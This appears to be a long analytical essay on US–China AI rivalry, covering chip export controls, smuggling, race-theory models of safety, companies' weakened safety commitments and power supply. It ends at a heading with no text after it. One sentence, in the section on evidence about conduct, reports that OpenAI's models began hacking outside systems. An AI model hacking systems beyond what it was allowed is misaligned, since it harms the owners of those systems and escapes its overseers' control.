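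In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chips, that making more for China will not use factory capacity American buyers need, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

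Few H200s have reached mainland China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Grunewald also estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. Renting chips remotely was generally legal until November 2026. A Chinese company could rent advanced chips from a foreign data centre whose owner was not Chinese, although it needed a licence to buy the same chips, even for a subsidiary abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that licence requirement in May.

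Megaspeed's business relied on this difference. The Singapore company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's stock in late 2025, at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

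The evidence that somebody smuggled chips is stronger than the evidence against Megaspeed. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips, which are newer and more powerful than the H200, in a Shanghai data centre. The site is linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shuoyao, a Chinese company, had pledged a rack of the chips as collateral for a $14 million loan. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "ordinary commercial cooperation".

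In another case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

The largest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). That would be about a million chips if each used as much power as those in the 200,000-chip supercomputer of 2025, or fewer if they were newer models.

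The public evidence that AI servers reach China despite the controls comes from customs records. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of the servers China imports this way are ordinary ones, which are legal. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is in the price range of AI servers.

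These records support only part of the estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy 220,000 chips, which need about a third of a gigawatt of power. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes the public figures do not show. Nanos and colleagues believe that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source, but they rely partly on private data that outsiders cannot check.

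Even the smaller figure is awkward for Amodei's January 2025 argument that a $1 billion trade could be hidden but that one of $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, would be hard to hide. The $11 billion trade left traces in customs records, but the servers apparently still reached China.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was his first public admission. Because the admission hurts Nvidia, it is good evidence that smuggling happens, but Huang did not estimate how much.

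*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang defended his earlier statements when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. "It was not a lie," he replied, adding that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia's inspectors "to look at some of the boxes".

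In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia now has software called Fleet Intelligence to help find its chips, which might also interest inspectors under a future agreement.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Shilov (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List in November 2026. Listing one company doesn't stop another from renting out chips in the same way, but the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November covers the whole chip-rental business.

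The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the shipper knows the centre will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a Chinese company. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. It controls the chips rather than defining renting as an export, so an owner who starts renting them to Chinese customers years after buying them also needs a licence.

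A "significant" volume is more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H200s would reach that threshold, so the rule also covers data centres far smaller than the giant training sites. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case and is accepting public comments for 60 days.

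The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

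Chinese companies still have some ways to get access to chips. They can rent them for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers and social media users see. The same chips can train a language model, so somebody would have to check how the companies use them. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

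Companies and banks reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. If smuggled and rented chips really are almost half of China's AI compute, strict enforcement could hurt Chinese developers more than any earlier control.

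### What China can make for itself

Chinese developers themselves complain about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In May 2026, he was still blaming a lack of compute for the smaller size of Chinese models. Executives have some incentive to blame chips instead of their own work, but estimates of chip output support their claims.

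Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes fewer of them. Multiplying the two differences, Epoch AI puts Huawei's total compute output at about 1/25 of Nvidia's (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Huawei plans to pack more compute into each chip, connect more chips into a single system and improve its software. Somala and Bye expect big improvements by 2030, but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia because the export controls restrict what it most needs to grow.

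Memory is one bottleneck. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that no Chinese memory maker was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume in November 2026. Huawei ships its own version but has not named the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this memory Huawei can get. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, is due to go on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

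Chinese chips are nevertheless good enough for serious work. Zhipu has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it by July 2026 (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). But a gigawatt measures electrical power, and Chinese chips generally do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

### Time bought, or a competitor built?

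Supporters and critics of the controls have both been partly right. Supporters say the controls buy time. Critics, including Huang, say the controls create a Chinese rival by giving it customers it would otherwise have struggled to find.

| Prediction | Who expected it | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers have much less compute | Supporters | Yes, even with smuggled and rented chips |
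| Chinese chipmakers stay far behind | Supporters | Yes, by a factor of about 25 in total compute |
| Chinese models stay behind | Supporters | Yes, but only by months |
| Chinese customers switch to Chinese chips | Critics | Yes, though many still want Nvidia's |
| Chinese chips win customers abroad | Critics | Very few so far |

The critics' best evidence comes from the Chinese market. Eric Xu of Huawei says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although he admits that the figures are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Deng reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate that market (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026).

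Beijing's own policies have also helped Huawei grow. Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry before 2022, and it has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington said H20 sales could resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any "backdoors". In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

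Chinese companies evidently still wanted Nvidia's products. Grunewald cites a report that one network of traders moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, six times his estimate for licensed H200s. Licensed sales were therefore probably slow because of Beijing's caution and the terms of the licences more than a lack of demand. This weakens Huang's argument that wider sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

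But the controls probably made Beijing more determined to develop its own chips. In 2025 the American government banned, allowed and then taxed the same chip within five months. A Chinese company that planned its data centres around Nvidia's chips could not know whether it could buy more the next year, so even a slower Chinese chip became attractive as insurance.

Which effect matters more again depends on timing. Amodei expects the critical period for AI to end by 2030, and Somala and Bye forecast that Huawei will probably still be behind Nvidia then. If AI's transformation takes longer, the critics' case is stronger.

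Nobody has measured how much the controls have slowed China down. Chinese models were roughly four to nine months behind American ones in 2026, but they might have trailed without any controls, because American companies started earlier and spent more. The small gap also shows how much Chinese developers can do with less compute, through efficient designs and copying. But even if its best model scores well on tests, a company with few chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, and it would struggle to run thousands of AI agents on research at once.

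### Bargaining chip or proof of hostility?

Controls could help cooperation if Washington offered to relax them in return for something it wanted. In 2025 both governments showed that they will trade this way. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal on magnets.

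The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. In September the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced its rare-earth rules covering magnets made anywhere in the world. Under the trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended the American rule until 9 November 2026, unless the suspension is extended, and China delayed its rules for a year.

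These deals prevented economic damage, but Washington gave up chip restrictions in exchange for minerals and trade, not limits on dangerous AI. Beijing also learned from them that cutting off supplies works. After Washington allowed chip sales in return for a share of the revenue, Chinese officials had more reason to doubt that it considered the chips a security threat.

Chinese officials can also point out that the stated aims have widened. In 2022 the bureau wrote about military modernisation and surveillance. In November 2026 it wrote that the new restrictions would "undermine the ability" of companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips. It gave military reasons, but the restrictions also apply to companies that make AI for hospitals. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, and might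 then see a proposed safety limit as another way to do so.

This distrust has not stopped the two governments from talking. They agreed to set up the incident channel in September 2026, while the controls were in force, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. But an incident channel requires each side to give up little. An agreement to limit training would require far more trust, and nothing so far shows that the two countries could reach one while Washington is tightening its chip controls.

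The controls may also be hard to trade for a safety agreement, because a president who offered chips in return would face opposition from both parties. At the Senate hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door to advanced chips reaching China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, was just as opposed to letting the Chinese military use American AI technology.

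The longer Washington waits to offer to relax the controls, the less the offer will be worth to Beijing, because Chinese chips are improving. Supporters who want the controls both to delay China and to win concessions will have to choose at some point, because Washington would have to let China buy the chips in exchange for the concessions.

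## Does rivalry make AI developers less careful?

Amodei wants chip controls to give American developers a lead, and hopes they will use part of it to work on safety. He assumes that developers are more careful when their rivals are further behind. Economists and political scientists have modeled such races, and most of their models support this assumption, but some imply the opposite under certain conditions.

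### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the simplest models of an AI race. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

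Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower's choice works like this:

1. If it stays back, the leader wins, and the follower can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level.
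2. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*.
3. It would then win, with an expected payoff of almost *s* − *d*.
4. It therefore stays back only if *s* − *d* is at most (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it sets its safety level *s* to *d*/*e*, or to 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

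A lead of 0.2 means the follower would have to give up a fifth of the safety scale to draw level. If *e* is 1, the leader picks a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.4, the leader picks 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose total safety without being overtaken. The same lead can therefore be dangerous or harmless, depending on how much the follower minds losing.

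The rule also works with several rivals, if the leader uses the lowest *d*/*e* among them. For example, an American developer might have a domestic rival 0.1 behind, whose enmity is 0.4, and a Chinese rival 0.2 behind, whose enmity is 0.8. Both give a limit of 0.25, so a more hostile rival can exert as much pressure as a less hostile one even if it is further behind.

These numbers are only illustrations. The lead in the model is an amount of safety, and nobody knows how to convert that into months.

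### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some upper limit. A higher limit means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
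|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest here when teams don't know where they stand, because they then gain less, on average, by cutting corners. According to the paper's abstract, more information increases the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge an exception, which appears in the second row. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks whenever that capability is low, but when both capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks only if the other team is close.

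More teams usually increase the risk, because the leader is more likely to have somebody close behind. With full information, an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk by making it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win.

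In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race. The team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a higher score improves its chances. A team that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 77 per cent if it is 6. In the model, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. In the paper's main example, secrecy becomes safer when decisiveness rises above about 6.

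They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Published comparisons of American and Chinese models could ease or intensify the rivalry, depending on how much a small lead in AI matters. Governments are probably better off knowing where they stand if a small lead brings only a small advantage. But if a lead of a few weeks could be decisive, learning that the race is close would give both sides a reason to drop precautions.

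Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side, not just the winner, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care because their own precautions protect them less. AI resembles this version of the race, since several companies run powerful models at once and any of them could have an accident.

### When a close race is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state that learns enough can use the technology without risk, but its rival may reach that point first.

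A follower waits if it has little chance of winning or could accept losing. In those cases, the danger rises if the follower catches up. But a hostile follower whose technology is good enough to win will take the risk of using it too early. If that follower caught up, the danger would fall, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. Stafford and colleagues compare the hostile follower to a runner who can still win, but only by taking an illegal shortcut.

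Falling behind could lead China either to give up or to take more risks. Its shortage of chips may put winning out of reach, but its best models are only months behind, and Beijing might see an American superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If so, export controls that leave China behind but still in contention could make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues are wary of concluding that anyone should help a follower catch up. They think reducing hostility or persuading both sides not to deploy the technology may work better.

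People seem to become less careful when they fall behind a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Players in an experiment have much less to lose than governments, so governments may behave differently.

Safety research can also backfire in Stafford and colleagues' model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful technology if each use carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. When research brings that risk just below 17 per cent, both states use the technology at every stage, and the total danger rises. Further improvements reduce the danger. This is a reason for caution about small safety gains in weapons that armies have so far refused to deploy, but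 a poor argument against safety research at companies that already release their best models quickly.

### What one careful company can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies instead of states. In its model, three companies start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the share of compute that all three used for making models more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

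Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither figure is a finding. Gan also chose the strength of rivalry that would make companies put half their compute into this research. The model therefore cannot prove that rivalry makes companies hurry, but it does show how much rivalry would be needed to explain such haste. In the model, impatience for profits and the fact that other people share the harm together provide less than a tenth of the incentive needed.

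One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all companies, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Stopping may be even harder if companies cannot see what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that face a high risk of disaster and would stop if and only if their rivals did. When monitoring is poor, these firms enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that another will stop first.

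*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a somewhat better outlook. It models two firms that cause a disaster only if they get too far ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes holding back easier to sustain.

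### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies' safety policies offer some evidence from outside the models. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the danger had really changed, to announce the decision and to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

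In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2025 version had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote in that version already let Anthropic lower those safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without them.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied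 on when making important decisions.

Anthropic now makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- **If it has a significant lead:** It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead has gone.
- **If all its close competitors can make such an argument:** It will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models if necessary.
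- **If a competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more:** It will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict, since Anthropic would take as much care as its lead allowed. None of the three commitments covers a careless rival that is level with Anthropic, which is the most dangerous case in the Armstrong model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

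Anthropic gives competition as its reason for weakening its safety promises, which is good evidence that competition has this effect. The company says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the expectation of careless rivals was enough to prompt the change. But a company may also find it convenient to blame its competitors for a choice it wanted to make anyway.

Evidence about conduct is harder to interpret. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report described in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That was careless, but it doesn't show they were worried about a competitor.

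### American rivals and Chinese ones

Neither company's clause mentions nationality. OpenAI could in principle relax its safeguards because of a Chinese open-weight model or because of one from Google.

The strongest day-to-day pressure on American developers probably comes from other American companies, which have the closest rival models and compete for many of the same customers, engineers and investors. Basu reports that in late September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors who compare the two companies would give both a reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

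Rivalry with China affects how careful American AI developers are more through politics than directly. As Amodei points out, a law could slow all the American companies together, but politicians who oppose such a law often argue that it would let China win the race.

### China as an argument against state laws

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so American states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

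The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws, and rivalry is one of its main reasons. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order says the United States is racing adversaries for supremacy in AI and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The Senate, however, voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

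The argument that regulation will make American companies lose to China is weak against the laws that states have passed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the California and New York laws, so leading companies had already begun much of the work the states require. Having to publish a document will not make a company that spends billions of dollars on data centres lose to China. Opponents have a better case against having to follow many different state laws.

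The argument is much stronger against a rule that would really slow development, such as compulsory approval before each release. A delay of several months could use up most of the American lead. But in Gan's model, only a limit on speed reduces the risk by much. Requiring every company to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety, five times the usual share, lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent.

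In September 2026 the White House chose a voluntary approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord promising "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

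### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government also punished a company for insisting on limits to how its AI could be used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but officials refused any restrictions, The Next Web reported in October. Pete Hegseth, the war secretary, then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists seven other companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Having so many suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to do without one of them.

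Courts have reached different conclusions about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one version of the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

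Other developers now know that limits on military use can be expensive. However, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military and intelligence agencies may use a model, not how carefully developers train or test it. Rivalry with China makes the Pentagon more eager to have AI, but officials might have rejected a supplier's conditions even without that rivalry. Anthropic also kept its limits and continued to fight in court, so such pressure doesn't always work.

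### Safety work in China

If developers that are behind take more risks, we would expect Chinese developers to be less careful than American ones. Chinese companies have published few safety tests, which fits that prediction, and Anthropic has criticised them for it.

But Chinese companies have also made promises. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams (Singer 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers published safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature*. They rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024, and said DeepSeek's additional controls made it safer. DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to download eight months earlier,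 and users who run it themselves can leave out the additional controls.

Rivalry is only one possible reason for the shortage of published tests. Chinese developers have less compute to spare for testing, and their models have generally been less capable and therefore less dangerous. Chinese regulators have also concentrated on the content that models produce for the public, and companies may run tests without publishing them. The available evidence indicates that Chinese developers disclose less, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from trying to catch up with the United States.

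### Care that survives competition

Developers have also added safety measures during the race. When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, it also introduced regular reports on the risks of its models. At least 200 employees must see each report in full. For its most capable models, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company may publish their criticisms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices meet the requirements of California and the European Union. In August 2026 several companies went to Washington to review a plan for the government to vet frontier models before release, though Fortune (2026) reported that taking part would be voluntary and the details secret.

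Most of these measures take little time away from development, because reports, audits and tests can continue while a company trains its next model. A pause would stop that training. Competition therefore seems to have weakened promises to stop much more than promises to check and disclose. In September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company launched a range of new products the same week.

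Competition can also reward care. A bank will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete its records, and a developer with a reputation for accidents will lose customers. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed the White House accord, he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards could spread good practice.

But customers mostly pay for the kinds of safety that help them. They may dislike a safeguard that blocks their own requests, as Hugging Face found when it turned to a Chinese model to contain an attack. A buyer can soon tell whether an agent makes mistakes in its accounts, but not whether the same model would help a stranger build a biological weapon. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers, so sales alone give the company little reason to prevent one.

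## Does electricity decide who leads, and does BRICS energy policy matter?

China has plenty of electricity and too few advanced chips, while American developers can buy the best chips but often struggle to find sites with enough power to run them. A power shortage could slow the growth of the American lead, but China's spare electricity is unlikely to close the gap while Chinese developers are short of chips.

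### Power in the two countries

China's generating capacity, the most its power plants can produce at once, reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October 2026, up 10.9 per cent from a year earlier, according to official figures in 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The United States added 53 gigawatts in 2025, the most since 2002, and developers planned to add 86 in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

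| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added | 53 gigawatts in 2025 | About 409 gigawatts in the year to October 2026 |
| Growth in generation | 2.7% in 2026 (forecast) | 1.8% in January to October 2026 (larger producers) |
| Electricity used by data centres in 2024 | 184 to 231 terawatt-hours | 140 terawatt-hours |
| Data centres' approximate share of all electricity | 4 to 5% | Less than 2% |

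China added almost eight times as much capacity as the United States, yet its generation grew more slowly. About three quarters of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which depend on the weather. In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese plants produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, or about a third of the time. That was 214 hours fewer than a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Some of the fall comes from the added solar panels, which produce nothing at night, but slow growth in demand probably left other plants idle too.

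This spare capacity matters more for AI than the headline figure does. Chinese data centres use so little of the country's electricity that doubling their number would barely strain the national supply, although some cities might still need new power lines.

The American total for 2026 includes 24 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. Operators had installed only 8.3 gigawatts by the end of June, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). EIA expects American generation to reach almost 4,390 terawatt-hours in 2026 and to grow by only 1.2 per cent in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026). The 2026 increase would be about 115 terawatt-hours, enough to run 13 one-gigawatt data centres for a year if nobody else used it.

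Data centres already account for much of the growth in US electricity demand. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that commercial electricity use, which includes data centres, is expected to rise by 3.7 per cent in 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent for the country as a whole. According to 财联社's *EIA大幅下调油价预期，预计美国今明两年用电需求创新高* (2026), the EIA expects businesses to use more electricity than households for the first time.

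The strain is worst in particular regions. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has many data centres. It holds auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available. The auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs for a reliable supply, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours* (2026). EIA forecast in its October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) that wholesale prices in 2026 would rise by 41 per cent in the PJM region and fall by 23 per cent in part of the Northwest.

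New gas plants could help, since they can run at night and in still weather. But *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) points to a shortage of gas turbines and to doubts about how much power data centres will need. A utility that builds a plant for a data centre that never opens may leave its other customers with the bill, so state regulators have good reason to examine deals between utilities and data centres, even though their reviews take time.

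### A higher price or a longer wait

Capacity statistics do not record how long a data centre waits for its grid connection. Yet the wait can cost a developer far more than expensive electricity. For a one-gigawatt data centre running at full load, the sums are:

- **Electricity used in a year:** 1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours, or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours.
- **Cost of paying 3 cents more per kilowatt-hour:** 8.76 billion × $0.03 = about $263 million a year.
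- **Cost of building and equipping the site:** about $30 billion, the reported cost of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi.
- **Cost per year if the owner writes it all off over five years:** $6 billion.

The price gap is therefore less than 1 per cent of the construction cost and about 4 per cent of the yearly write-off. The $30 billion figure is for a single project, reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But its scale is plausible, because the supercomputer that cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts in 2025 works out at about $23 billion per gigawatt.

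If the site is finished but has no power, its owner loses $6 billion in value a year, or $500 million a month, so a 16-day delay costs as much as a year of the higher electricity price. That somewhat overstates the loss, because buildings last longer than five years and a developer who expects a delay can put off buying chips. But even if the only cost were interest on the $30 billion, at 8 per cent a year, a delay of about 40 days would cost as much as a year of the price gap.

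Waiting for power also slows the United States in the race itself, and a year's wait is longer than most estimates of its lead over China. Long waits across the country would limit how much compute the largest companies could add, though a single delayed site would not set the country back a year, since those companies have others. It is therefore rational for a developer to accept expensive electricity, or to build its own gas plant, if it can start months sooner.

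### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

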